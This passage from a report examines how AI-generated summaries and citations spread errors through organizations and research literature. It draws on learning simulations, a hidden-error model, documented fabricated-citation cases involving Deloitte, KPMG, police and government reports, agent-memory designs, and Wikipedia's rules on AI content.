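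AI reviewers could lower the threshold further. Kuhle supposes that an AI reviewer accepts every paper that agrees with it and a dissenting paper with probability $r$, which makes the threshold $1 - 1/(q(1+r))$. If the reviewer accepts half the dissenting papers, the threshold falls from 37.5% to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of them, the summary repeats the AI system's error even when no author used AI, because the reviewer has rejected too many correct papers.

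This result is mathematical, and nobody has observed a literature crossing the threshold. It also relies on simple assumptions. A language model doesn't necessarily count papers when it summarizes them, and careful authors don't always make independent mistakes. For example, the four influential amyloid papers that Greenberg traced all came from one laboratory. Authors who use AI may also still do some independent work. If only half of the AI-written papers simply adopt the AI system's answer, the threshold doubles to 75%.

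A company rarely has hundreds of independent records about one question. The importer team has one decision note, and the summary, launch note and FAQ all derive from it. Even if the team carefully limited AI writing, counting documents would give the wrong answer, because two documents already contain the false approval and only one contains the correct decision. The assistant has to prioritize the decision note because it records the decision itself.

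### What fast conformity does to an organization

Learning from a shared source can reduce the amount of independent knowledge in an organization, because employees give up beliefs of their own, some of which are right. March (1991) simulated this in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, long before companies had AI assistants.

Reality in the simulation is a list of facts, each randomly set to 1 or −1. Each employee holds a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about each fact, and so does the "organizational code", which stands for the organization's shared rules and accepted knowledge. In each round, an employee who differs from the code on a fact adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability. The code learns from employees whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its own, and is more likely to change when more of them disagree with it. Eventually the employees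 and the code all agree, and any remaining errors are permanent.

Suppose ten employees know that the importer fails on very large files, but the organizational code records that it handles them. If each employee adopts the code's version with probability 0.9 in each round, on average only one still knows about the problem after one round. With a probability of 0.1, about six still know after five rounds, which leaves much more time for their knowledge to correct the code. March found that organizations could end up knowing more when employees conformed slowly, because differences in what employees believed lasted long enough to improve the code.

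March's basic simulation favors the organization in one way, because the code can identify the better-informed employees. It also puts the organization at a disadvantage, because nobody observes reality again after the start. A tester could recover the lost fact by rerunning the large-file test, but the simulation includes no such test.

New employees can bring in beliefs that didn't come from the code. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, found that a low level of staff turnover reduced the harm from fast conformity. Turnover might help less if new hires arrive with answers from the same AI system their colleagues use.

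An AI assistant could speed up conformity by giving everyone the wiki's position as soon as they ask, though March didn't model this. An assistant could equally help the code learn faster by collecting what employees know. The effect also depends on how people use the shared knowledge. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms that learned from one another. Diversity fell by 0.140 on their scale when firms copied the best competitor they could see, but by only 0.060 when firms chose from a shared list of practices after judging which would suit them.

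Their simulation also shows why popularity is a poor test of whether a practice still works. When the researchers completely changed which decisions worked, fewer than one in twelve of the listed practices lost support. The firms had all learned those practices under the old conditions, so their widespread use was not evidence that they worked under the new ones.

### One AI system or several

The speed of learning also matters in a model built specifically for AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start with people who each make one noisy observation of the same quantity. In every later round, people average their contacts' beliefs with the output of an AI system, which learns from everybody's beliefs:

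$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t) + \beta_i\,a(t),$$

$$a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t).$$

Here $p_i$ is person $i$'s belief, $T_{ij}$ is the weight they give to person $j$, and $\beta_i$ is how much they rely on the AI system. The system's output is $a$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that person $i$'s beliefs have in its training. In this model $\rho$ is the share of its previous output that the system keeps, so the system updates quickly when $\rho$ is low.

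The best possible result is the plain average of the original observations, but people usually don't reach it even without AI because they listen mostly to their own group. Suppose two thirds of a company's employees work in sales and the rest in engineering, and people are ten times as likely to have a contact in their own group as in the other. In the long run, sales observations carry 78% of the weight instead of 67%. An AI system that updates quickly learns these skewed beliefs and feeds them back to everyone.

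The main theorem gives a threshold for the updating speed $\rho$. Above it, essentially no choice of training weights improves the final belief in every situation the theorem covers, while below it some range of weights does. This is a demanding standard, because the situations include any level of reliance on AI and a wide range of separation between the groups. A system that updates faster than the threshold could still help a particular company whose structure its designers understand well.

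In another version of the model, sales and engineering each have first-hand information about a different topic, and each topic has its own AI system that learns only from the informed group. However fast they update, these local systems improve final beliefs about both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global system makes beliefs about at least one topic worse.

Part of this advantage comes from assuming that each local system learns only from people with first-hand information, and that those people rely on it more than the other group does. A real department may know less about its own topic than it thinks. The result supports building an importer assistant from the importer team's test results and decisions, but nobody has tested this comparison in companies.

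### "Knowledge collapse"

In the model above, people make their observations before the AI system arrives. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines whether people will keep making new ones. An engineer who works out why a customer's file fails gets that import working right away, and the work also teaches colleagues something about how the importer handles large files. If an AI system supplies the fix, the engineer has less reason to investigate, and colleagues learn less. As in Rogers' paradox, a choice that is sensible for each person can leave everyone with less knowledge to copy.

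The paper measures shared knowledge by its precision, $X$, which is high when people are nearly certain about the facts they have in common. It changes from one period to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda E_t} + \Sigma^2,$$

where $E_t$ is everyone's total effort, $\lambda$ is how much shared knowledge that effort produces, and $\Sigma^2$ is how much the world changes. If $\lambda E = 1$ and $\Sigma^2 = 0.5$, precision stays at 1. If effort halves and remains there, precision gradually falls to about 0.78. In the full model it would fall further, because specific knowledge is worth less to people who lack the general knowledge to use it. They therefore make even less effort.

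Whether this ends in collapse depends mainly on how strongly people's effort responds to a change in its reward, which is called the elasticity of effort. Collapse can sustain itself only if this elasticity is above 4. At 4, halving the reward would cut effort to one sixteenth. Above 4, a community with enough shared knowledge can keep it while the AI system is only moderately accurate, but once accuracy passes a critical level, shared knowledge falls toward zero from any starting point.

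With an elasticity below 4, shared knowledge settles at a positive level, but more accurate AI lowers that level. People's decisions can improve for a while because the AI advice is good, then get worse as they lose the knowledge they need to use it. In the model, better pooling of what people have learned always helps, so an assistant that spreads engineers' findings has the opposite effect from one that only replaces their work.

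### Objections to the collapse model

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical, makes decisions for only one period, and produces shared knowledge only as a by-product. Real communities have overlapping generations, including experienced people whose main work is to teach others and maintain what the group knows. AI doesn't remove their reason to do this, and even a small group of them would keep adding enough shared knowledge to stop it from falling to zero.

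In the original paper, an extension that adds knowledge from another source also rules out a complete loss. But a steady supply can be small. Two senior engineers might preserve the most important facts about the importer while the rest of the company's knowledge of it fades, and the company will eventually have to replace those engineers.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) emphasizes that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. Professional standards or curiosity may keep people investigating even when AI gives them an answer. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems, which would produce new shared knowledge. Studies that find people work faster with AI can't settle this, because they measure individual output and not what colleagues learn from it.

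The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted.

This fits the first step of the model, in which people who get private answers contribute less in public. It doesn't show that programmers know less, or that the remaining answers are wrong. Some of the discussion may have moved to company wikis and private chats, where researchers can't count it. Similarly, if questions in the importer team's channel suddenly dropped, an employer would have trouble telling whether the engineers were solving problems faster or each getting the same wrong answer in a separate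 chat.

### When every department loses the same expertise

When a company loses independent knowledge, errors in its AI system become harder to fix as well as to notice. Gerlach and Lange argue that people who rely on a prediction system can lose the expertise needed to fix it. If each department has its own system and experts, one department may still notice when another goes wrong. When the whole company shares one system, every department can lose expertise at once, and the remaining experts may have learned much of what they know from the system they are supposed to correct.

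In 2020, Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Liisa Välikangas asked whether advanced technology could end collaborative creativity in organizations. Collaboration also helps people find errors, partly because colleagues know different things. A meeting of sales, support and engineering adds little checking if all three prepare by asking the same assistant about the importer.

People may also overestimate how many independent checks remain, as the CIA division chief did with Curveball. A support lead who suspects the importer answer is wrong might stay silent because sales and engineering both seem to have confirmed it.

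How often this happens is unknown. Researchers have measured correlated errors between models, but no published study seems to have tracked whether a company's employees disagree less after it adopts a shared assistant, or whether they find fewer errors when they disagree.

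## Why reported errors can fall while hidden errors accumulate

Organizations usually count reported errors because they can't count hidden ones. If the importer team's error log gets shorter after the company adopts an AI assistant, the records may contain fewer errors, or people may be finding a smaller share of them.

### A calculation with assumed numbers

The numbers here are an illustration and don't come from a real company. Let $S_t$ be the number of hidden errors in the records at the start of month $t$. During the month, staff find and repair a share $p$ of them (the detection rate), while new documents add $\lambda$ errors. The next month therefore starts with

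$$S_{t+1} = (1-p)\,S_t + \lambda$$

hidden errors, and the log gains $pS_t$ entries. The stock stops changing when staff find errors as fast as new ones arrive, which happens at $S^* = \lambda/p$.

Before AI, staff write 1,000 claims a month and 5% are wrong, so $\lambda = 50$. They find 20% of the hidden errors each month, so the number of hidden errors is stable at $50/0.20 = 250$, and staff log 50 errors every month.

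With the assistant, the company produces 4,000 claims a month and only 2% are wrong, so $\lambda = 80$. But staff now open the source records less often, and rare errors are easier to miss, so the detection rate drops to 2%.

| Time since the company adopted AI | Hidden errors | Errors found that month |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 250 | 50 |
| First month | 250 | 5 |
| 1 year | 1,057 | 21 |
| 2 years | 1,691 | 34 |
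| 3 years | 2,188 | 44 |
| 4 years | 2,578 | 52 |
| Long run | 4,000 | 80 |

The number of logged errors falls by 90% in the first month, although the records contain as many errors as before. It stays below its old level for almost four years, by which time about 2,500 errors are hidden. A manager who tracks logged errors per 1,000 new claims would never see a warning, because that rate was 50 before AI and reaches only 20 in the long run.

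Once the number of hidden errors stops changing, the number found each month equals the number added, whatever the detection rate $p$ is. The log therefore doesn't show how long errors last. The average error lasts $1/p$ months, which is 5 months before AI and 50 months afterward.

The result depends on how far detection falls. If detection fell only to 10%, the log would return to its old level after about six months and the stock would settle at 800.

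The growth in the stock of errors also overstates the risk to someone reading a single claim, because the total number of claims grows too. If the company starts with 60,000 claims on file and keeps them all, the share that is wrong rises from 0.4% to about 1% in the first year and stays there for the next three. The share more than doubles, but that is far less than the tenfold rise in the stock.

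The formula leaves out copying. If each hidden error had a 2% chance per month of being copied into a new document, the stable stock before AI would rise only from 250 to about 278. At a 2% detection rate, copying would add errors as fast as people found them, so the stock would grow by 80 a month without leveling off.

### When less checking does no harm

A more accurate assistant could make up for the missing checks. At a detection rate of 2%, the stock of hidden errors ends below 250 if fewer than five new errors are added each month. With 4,000 claims a month, that requires an error rate below 0.125%, or one claim in 800. The company's records would then be better than before, even though its staff hardly check anything.

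In the first month, staff would report five errors, 2% of the 250 old ones, whether the assistant makes 80 new errors a month or four. Within a year, the monthly count would climb to 21 with the less accurate assistant but stay near five with the more accurate one. A count that starts rising after a sharp drop is therefore worth investigating, even while it is still well below its old level.

AI could also help people find errors, as CLAIRE did for the Wikipedia editors. If the detection rate rose to 50% while the assistant made 80 errors a month, staff would find 125 errors in the first month, and the stock of errors would fall toward 160. The log would look alarming while the records improved, and a manager who rewarded departments for short logs would discourage this improvement.

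So the log is hard to interpret without a separate estimate of $p$, and getting one takes deliberate testing. Accuracy tests may not help either, because answers can stay accurate while the independent evidence behind them shrinks.

### False sources in two consultancy reports

Nobody seems to have published the numbers needed to apply this calculation to a real organization. Documented cases give narrower evidence of how long particular false statements lasted and who noticed them. The table shows the time from each document's release or delivery to the first outside challenge with a known date.

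| Document | Released or delivered | Challenged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review for the Australian government | 4 July 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 7 weeks |
| KPMG's report on AI agents | 28 October 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 7½ months |
| West Midlands Police's report on Maccabi fans | 24 October 2025 | 23 November 2025 | 1 month |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | 10 April 2026 | by 26 April 2026 | about 2 weeks |
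| US report on children's health | 22 May 2025 | 29 May 2025 | 1 week |

Deloitte's review, in which Chris Rudge noticed the nonexistent works, examined a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Letters released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations include the journalist's query that began the affair. It listed two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had never written. It also listed a real article by Terry Carney that Deloitte had cited, under the wrong title, to support a principle of software design. According to the query, the article actually argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Fortune (2025) reports that the review also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

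Neither Deloitte nor the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations caught the invented works in the review. On 1 July, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues", which the department has also released. The list included footnote links that led to error pages. Broken links are common, and these may have had nothing to do with the invented works. But a link to an invented source can also lead to an error page, and someone who treats it as a formatting problem will miss that the source doesn't exist.

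The department learned about the false references from the media. According to The Nightly, its secretary, Natalie James, told senators, "My people should not be checking a third-party provider's footnotes." That is a reasonable expectation of an expensive assurance review, but it meant that nobody would have checked the footnotes if Deloitte hadn't.

Deloitte told Australia's finance department on 2 September that it had used generative AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Six days later, the employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it this, and asked for A$97,587.11 back.

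Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole document, and the department posted a corrected version on 3 October. Region reports that the new version removed more than a dozen errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte's letter also listed a revised summary of the court case and a new statement about the use of AI, details that the correction notice left out. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that another corrected version replaced that one on 3 February 2026. The notice doesn't specify what changed, but the repair took at least two attempts, the second more than five months after the journalist's query.

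The false statements in KPMG's *Total Experience* report lasted longer. The report described how companies in many countries were using AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, examined the report's 45 citations. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that only five are accurate, 28 combine a real source with false details such as a wrong title, and 12 are too vague to identify.

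GPTZero then checked whether the 33 identifiable sources supported the claims. Twelve did, seven did in part, and 14 didn't. One case study credited a Japanese railway with using AI agents to predict disruptions, but the best match for its source was a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

Only one of the five citations with accurate details fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 with false details. Checking that a source exists is therefore a poor substitute for reading it to see whether it supports the claim.

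GPTZero has a product to sell, but the Financial Times verified its findings. UBS called the claim about its use of AI "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* states that every organization named in the disputed examples rejected them. It is unclear how the report got through KPMG's checks. GPTZero suspects that nobody at the firm compared the claims with their sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed.

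KPMG withdrew the report and began reviewing how it came to be published. By then, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. The coverage repeated the claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. In KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published the same month, 71% did. The difference may have an innocent explanation, but withdrawing the report doesn't correct the articles that used the lower figure.

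### False claims in police and government documents

Cooke found that the most senior level of West Midlands Police had approved the force's report on Maccabi supporters, which included a match that never took place, before it went to the Safety Advisory Group. The police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, had received briefings and documents about the disorder in Amsterdam but raised no concerns about this evidence when he wrote to MPs on 20 November.

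The advisory group did ask for more evidence. On 9 October its chair requested a clearer rationale for banning away supporters, and the force replied the next day. The Home Affairs Committee found that this reply contained questionable claims, some of them from an AI search. When the chair later asked for a written account of the intelligence, the group received a longer document with more false claims. The chair would have done better to ask for the official Dutch reports, which the force already had.

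Some of the errors reversed what had happened. The Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force's report accused Maccabi supporters of "throwing innocent members of the public into the river".

The match went ahead on 6 November without Maccabi's supporters. The Sunday Times published the Dutch police's objections on 23 November, too late to change the decision. According to the committee, people inside the force had already disclosed the use of Copilot when the chief constable denied it to MPs, but nobody had told him. By August, the police watchdog, the IOPC, was investigating him and four others but had reached no findings.

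Even so, it is uncertain how much the false claims affected the ban. The force's oral briefing on 16 October, when the group decided to exclude the supporters, didn't repeat the errors in the earlier letter. But Cooke points out that the commanders who recommended the ban would have had the false claims in mind.

South Africa's draft national AI policy passed Cabinet twice, on 25 March and 1 April 2026 (Nozulela, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*, 2026). The government published it for public comment on 10 April. The news outlet News24 then discovered that some of its academic sources didn't exist. DLA Piper (2026) puts the share of invented academic references at at least 10%. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, called unchecked AI citations the most plausible explanation (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026).

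He announced the withdrawal of the whole draft on 26 April, and the formal notice followed on 12 June, as ITWeb reports. Because the policy was only a draft, the government could withdraw it before anyone had to follow it.

The Make America Healthy Again Commission, a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, published a report on children's health. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies didn't exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who was credited with one of them, said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the report. The Washington Post found web addresses in the report's notes containing a marker that OpenAI's software adds, which suggests AI use but doesn't establish that AI invented the studies.

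Deloitte maintained that its corrections didn't affect its findings, and African Insider reports that the South African department at first took the same view of its policy. They could be right about some of the conclusions. A claim can be true even if its citation is invented, and Deloitte's review also involved direct analysis of the computer system. But a reader can't trace a claim to a source that doesn't exist, and the Carney article shows that a citation error can accompany a misreading of the evidence. Someone has to check each affected claim before concluding that only the footnotes were wrong.

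### Why known cases may misrepresent the rest

Invented citations are unusually easy for outsiders to discover. Anyone can search for a book's title, and its supposed author can confirm that it doesn't exist. A missing condition in the importer's project page is much harder to discover, because a reader needs access to both the page and the decision note, and outsiders normally have neither.

Suppose AI use causes 100 errors, of which 10 are invented citations in public reports and 90 are lost conditions in internal records. If outsiders discover half of the invented citations and 1% of the lost conditions, they will find about five invented citations and one lost condition. Invented citations would then make up about 85% of the known errors but only 10% of all errors. This example uses assumed numbers, but it illustrates how much the known errors can differ from the full set.

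The search method can strengthen this effect. GPTZero found KPMG's report with an automated system that looks for bad citations, so it would have been less likely to flag a report with accurate citations and false conclusions. The detection times are also skewed, because the table can't include a document whose errors nobody has found, however old it is. Typical errors may therefore last longer than the ones listed.

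Outsiders exposed the errors in all five cases, but this is weak evidence that internal checks rarely work, because a company that catches an invented citation before publication has no reason to announce it. There is also no count of the AI-assisted reports that were accurate, so the five cases can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that Australian officials tried to look beyond the known case by asking other government departments whether they had concerns about Deloitte. A press report reposted by Media Dragon (2025) quotes a question to the firm about how it knew that similar errors didn't "remain undetected elsewhere". Asking departments about their concerns can't answer that question, because the employment department had no concerns about its footnotes until the journalist wrote.

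### Whether anyone has measured drift

Most of these errors were fabrications or misreadings in a single document, and one check before publication could have caught them. They are not examples of the gradual drift that comes from rewriting a page every week.

The police case comes closest to drift, since Cooke could compare successive accounts of the same events. He found the oral briefing of 7 October largely accurate. The letter of 10 October contained several false or unbalanced statements, and the report of 24 October repeated them and added more. The number of Dutch officers supposedly deployed rose from 2,000 in the letter to 5,000, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption", in the report. But the errors didn't increase steadily, because the briefing of 16 October left them out. And people wrote these accounts, with AI supplying only some of the material.

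For a letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references, or about one in 24,000. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers citing a nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

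These papers had been through journals' editorial checks, and Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers were still uncorrected. According to Practical Neurology, the audit couldn't determine whether AI, fraud or something else had caused the fabrications. The audit's validation measured how many flagged references were fabricated but not how many fabrications it had missed, so the true number could be higher.

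*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses a different method that doesn't require proving each citation false. Some citations never match a database for ordinary reasons, such as being in another language, so the study measures how far the share of unmatched citations has risen above its level before language models. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports the resulting estimate of about 146,932 hallucinated citations in four collections of papers in 2025 alone. This is far more than the *Lancet* audit found over three years, partly because *LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers many more fields and estimates a total instead of counting only confirmed cases.

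Both studies mostly provide information about $\lambda$, the arrival of new errors in the hidden-error calculation. Neither follows a set of claims to see whether repeated summarizing makes them drift from their sources. The hospital study by Steinkamp and colleagues followed copied text over six years, but it measured duplication, not accuracy. No published case seems to track how the gap between an organization's working records and their source records changes over time.

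The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers led nowhere, and interpreted a flat trend as an "equilibrium of decay". A second audit found that many of these apparent errors came from reading references from PDF files. The revised paper withdraws the 17% rate, the equilibrium claim and the projections based on them. It recommends reading the original source files where possible and checking a sample of supposed errors by hand.

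*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a search of computing-education papers that produced 464 suspicious references. After cautious manual checking, only 30 counted as hallucinated. An organization that skipped the manual check and reported all 464 would have overstated its problem about fifteenfold.

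## How records can keep claims traceable to their evidence

People found most of the errors described so far by going back to a source record. An organization can make this easier by noting, beside each claim people act on, which record supports it and who has checked the claim against that record.

### What a traceable claim needs

The essay *When AI summaries become your sources* suggests what to store. The table applies that advice to a corrected summary of the importer decision, and its dates are invented.

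| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The team may switch the importer on for internal accounts once the retry tests pass. Customer rollout remains unapproved. |
| Source | Decision note, version of 3 March, second paragraph |
| Kind of record | Derived (AI-written summary) |
| Review status | The tester checked both sentences against that version on 5 March. Nobody has found the retry test result yet. |
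| Owner | The launch manager |
| Superseded by | Nothing so far |

The source field gives the passage because a link to the wiki's front page would leave the reader to search for it, and the version because somebody may have edited the decision note since. The "derived" label shows that a different record settles what the team decided. The review entry lists what the tester compared, so nobody should mistake it for confirmation that the retry tests passed. The owner is the person to tell if the page is wrong.

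Suppose the team approves customer rollout on 14 April. The owner marks the old claim as superseded and links it to the new decision, but doesn't delete it. Someone who later asks why the company refused a customer in March can still find the reason. The mark also lets search software leave out superseded passages, which it can't identify from similarity scores.

### Why a citation doesn't prove support

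On Wikipedia, an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French sources that were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. In *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, 林 (2026) describes how volunteers now check whether citations support the text. One volunteer has built an AI tool to help, but it also makes mistakes.

A source can also contain the right words without establishing the claim. If a product lead says in a meeting that customers can have the importer on Monday, the transcript proves that the lead said so, but whether this counts as approval depends on who has the authority to approve a rollout. If no record settles the question, the essay recommends writing "customer approval not established by these records" and asking the decision's owner. An assistant required to answer yes or no might instead infer approval from the launch plan.

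### Rules for summaries and other derived records

The fields work only if the organization also controls how it makes and reuses derived records. Above all, it should leave source records unaltered and put any correction in a new, dated entry. Inspectors couldn't check the West Midlands officer's email because the handwritten notes it was based on were gone. An unaltered record can still be wrong, but people can at least check what it contained when others relied on it.

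Organizations should write each new summary from the source records, not from the previous summary, so that if one version leaves out a condition, the next can still include it.

A draft also needs a review before it can serve as a source, and the sales manager's saved answer never had one. The company could keep unreviewed drafts out of the index or include them with a label. Search software usually gives the language model a passage rather than the whole page, so a label that appears only at the top of the page can be missing from the answer. To prevent this, the software has to store the label with every passage, and the assistant has to show it.

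Corrections need to reach every dependent text. If each derived record lists its sources, software can reverse those lists to find everything that relies on a given record. When someone corrects the importer summary, the owners of the launch note and the FAQ get a request to recheck their pages. A request is safer than an automatic rewrite, which could introduce new errors. US intelligence agencies had no such lists when they withdrew Curveball's reporting. Even good lists won't include a sentence that somebody pasted into an email or repeated to a customer on the phone.

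### An experiment with disposable summaries

Nobody seems to have tested this whole set of rules in a company. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that keep notes on past tasks. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) built an agent that keeps its original logs and throws its summaries away.

The log of each task contains the instructions, the agent's actions, what it observed and whether it succeeded. Before a new task, the agent looks up logs of similar past attempts. It can read them directly, or have a model turn them into a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. It chooses among these mainly by what has worked on similar tasks. Afterward it deletes the guidance and keeps the new log. The researchers call this design Anti-Persistence.

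They tested it on household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and elementary science tasks in ScienceWorld, each with three models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. The agents practiced on 50 tasks in each of ten rounds, then attempted tasks they hadn't practiced. The table averages the final results over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent kept | Success (%) | Model calls per task |
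|---|---|---|
| Logs, with new guidance for each task (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9 | 9.3 |
| Logs only | 53.5 | 9.5 |
| Guidance only | 49.0 | 10.2 |
| Logs and guidance | 49.3 | 9.5 |

A basic agent with no memory of earlier tasks succeeded 40.6% of the time, so every kind of memory helped on average. But agents that kept guidance alongside the logs did worse than those that kept only the logs, which suggests that keeping the originals didn't cancel the harm from stored summaries.

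The saving in model calls is too small to matter much, and it depends on one combination, Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld. Without that combination, keeping only the logs would have taken fewer calls. A low count can also mean the agent gave up early. With both logs and guidance, Llama-4-Scout averaged about one call per task in ScienceWorld and succeeded only 7.2% of the time.

Anti-Persistence also has a way of choosing how to use its logs, which the other designs lack, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the guidance. A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent deleted its guidance or stored it for later use. Deleting it raised success by 3.3 to 28 percentage points across the four combinations tested.

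Reviewing the guidance had mixed results. In WebShop, GPT-5.5 vetted each new piece of guidance before the guidance-only agent could store it, and success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added vetted guidance to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They tested this with one model on one benchmark and give no estimate of uncertainty, so the size of either change is doubtful. These results are still a reason not to assume that a reviewed summary is harmless once people or software use it in place of the originals.

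Original logs can carry errors forward too. If bad guidance leads the agent to take a wrong action, the log accurately records that action, and the next round of guidance may recommend it again. Similarly, suppose a salesperson believes the launch note and emails a customer to promise the importer. The email does record the promise, but an assistant rebuilding the project page from every original record could mistake it for evidence of approval. The decision note has to take priority on whether the importer was approved.

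### The SSGM ledger

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposed the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework in March 2026. The agent has a working memory that it can edit and a ledger of raw observations that it can only add to. Periodically, a reconciliation step replays the ledger and corrects the working memory.

If each rewrite adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total after $T$ rewrites can reach $T\epsilon$. Reconciling after every $N$ rewrites keeps the total below about $N\epsilon$, plus whatever error reconciliation leaves behind, however long the agent runs. The proof assumes this remainder doesn't grow over time, which is difficult to ensure in practice. The paper proposes experiments but reports none, so SSGM is untested.

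The importer page shows what an organization could gain from occasional reconciliation. Suppose, as before, that each rewrite keeps 98% of the original details still on the page. Suppose also that rebuilding the page from the decision note and all the minutes brings it back to 98% of the original details.

| Method over 20 weeks | Sets of minutes read | Lowest share of original details on the page |
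|---|---|---|
| Update last week's page every week | 20 | 67% |
| Rebuild every fifth week and update in between | 66 | 90% |
| Rebuild every week | 210 | 98% |

In this example, rebuilding every fifth week recovers most of the lost details with less than a third of the reading that weekly rebuilding requires. The real advantage could be smaller, because a model may miss more details when it reads 20 sets of minutes at once.

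SSGM also checks each update before it enters working memory, and rejects any that contradict a set of protected facts. If one protected fact is that customer rollout is still unapproved, the check would block the false launch note. It would accept the summary that led to the error, because "the team approved the new importer" leaves out a condition without contradicting a protected fact. In April, it would also reject the genuine approval until somebody changed the protected fact. The paper illustrates this danger with a user who moves to a new address.

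A further filter hides old information. It gives each item in the working memory a weight that falls with the time since the system last successfully retrieved it:

$$w = e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the system last retrieved an entry, $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight falls and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the decline. With $\eta = 30$ days and $\kappa = 1$, the decision note's entry has a weight of 0.05 if the system last retrieved it 90 days ago, while a false launch note retrieved yesterday has a weight of 0.97. The filter could therefore hide a valid record that the system hasn't retrieved lately and keep showing a false one that it retrieved recently. A superseded mark avoids this because it depends on whether somebody has replaced the claim, regardless of how often people look it up.

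### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia uses versions of several of these rules. Its verifiability policy requires a citation for every quotation and for any material that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must directly support the material, and the editor who adds or restores the material must show that it does. An editor can therefore remove an unsupported claim without proving it false. In many companies the burden falls on the person who doubts a claim, so the launch note would stand until somebody disproved it.

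404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on 20 March 2026, volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia accepted a ban on using language models to create articles. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the previous guideline covered only new articles written from scratch, while the new one also covers additions to existing articles. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force in October. German-language Wikipedia had voted for its own ban in February, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

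Editors may still use AI for translation and for basic copyediting of their own writing. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that even these edits can change a sentence so that its sources no longer support it. Wikipedia's information page on large language models says editors shouldn't paste raw AI text into drafts either. Editors who are reasonably certain that AI wrote a passage can act on it without first identifying a specific error. Editors may also use AI to look for problems, such as a fact box that disagrees with the article.

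The rule is this broad partly because AI can write an article in seconds, while a volunteer has to open every source to check it. 404 Media quotes a complaint that "editors were being overwhelmed" by reports of AI-related problems.

Wikipedia doesn't accept AI-written works as sources unless a reliable publisher has checked them, but this rule is hard to enforce. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references and footnotes cited 2,187 French-language news sites that the outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Some of the sites' articles may be accurate, so the figure doesn't show how many claims are wrong.

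Wikipedia's ban depends partly on who wrote a text, whereas the essay on AI summaries recommends reviewing a claim and its support the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The difference makes sense because Wikipedia receives text from strangers and relies on volunteers to check it, while a company knows who filed a summary and can hold that person responsible. A company that wants AI to write its minutes can't adopt the ban, but it can put the burden of proof on whoever files them.

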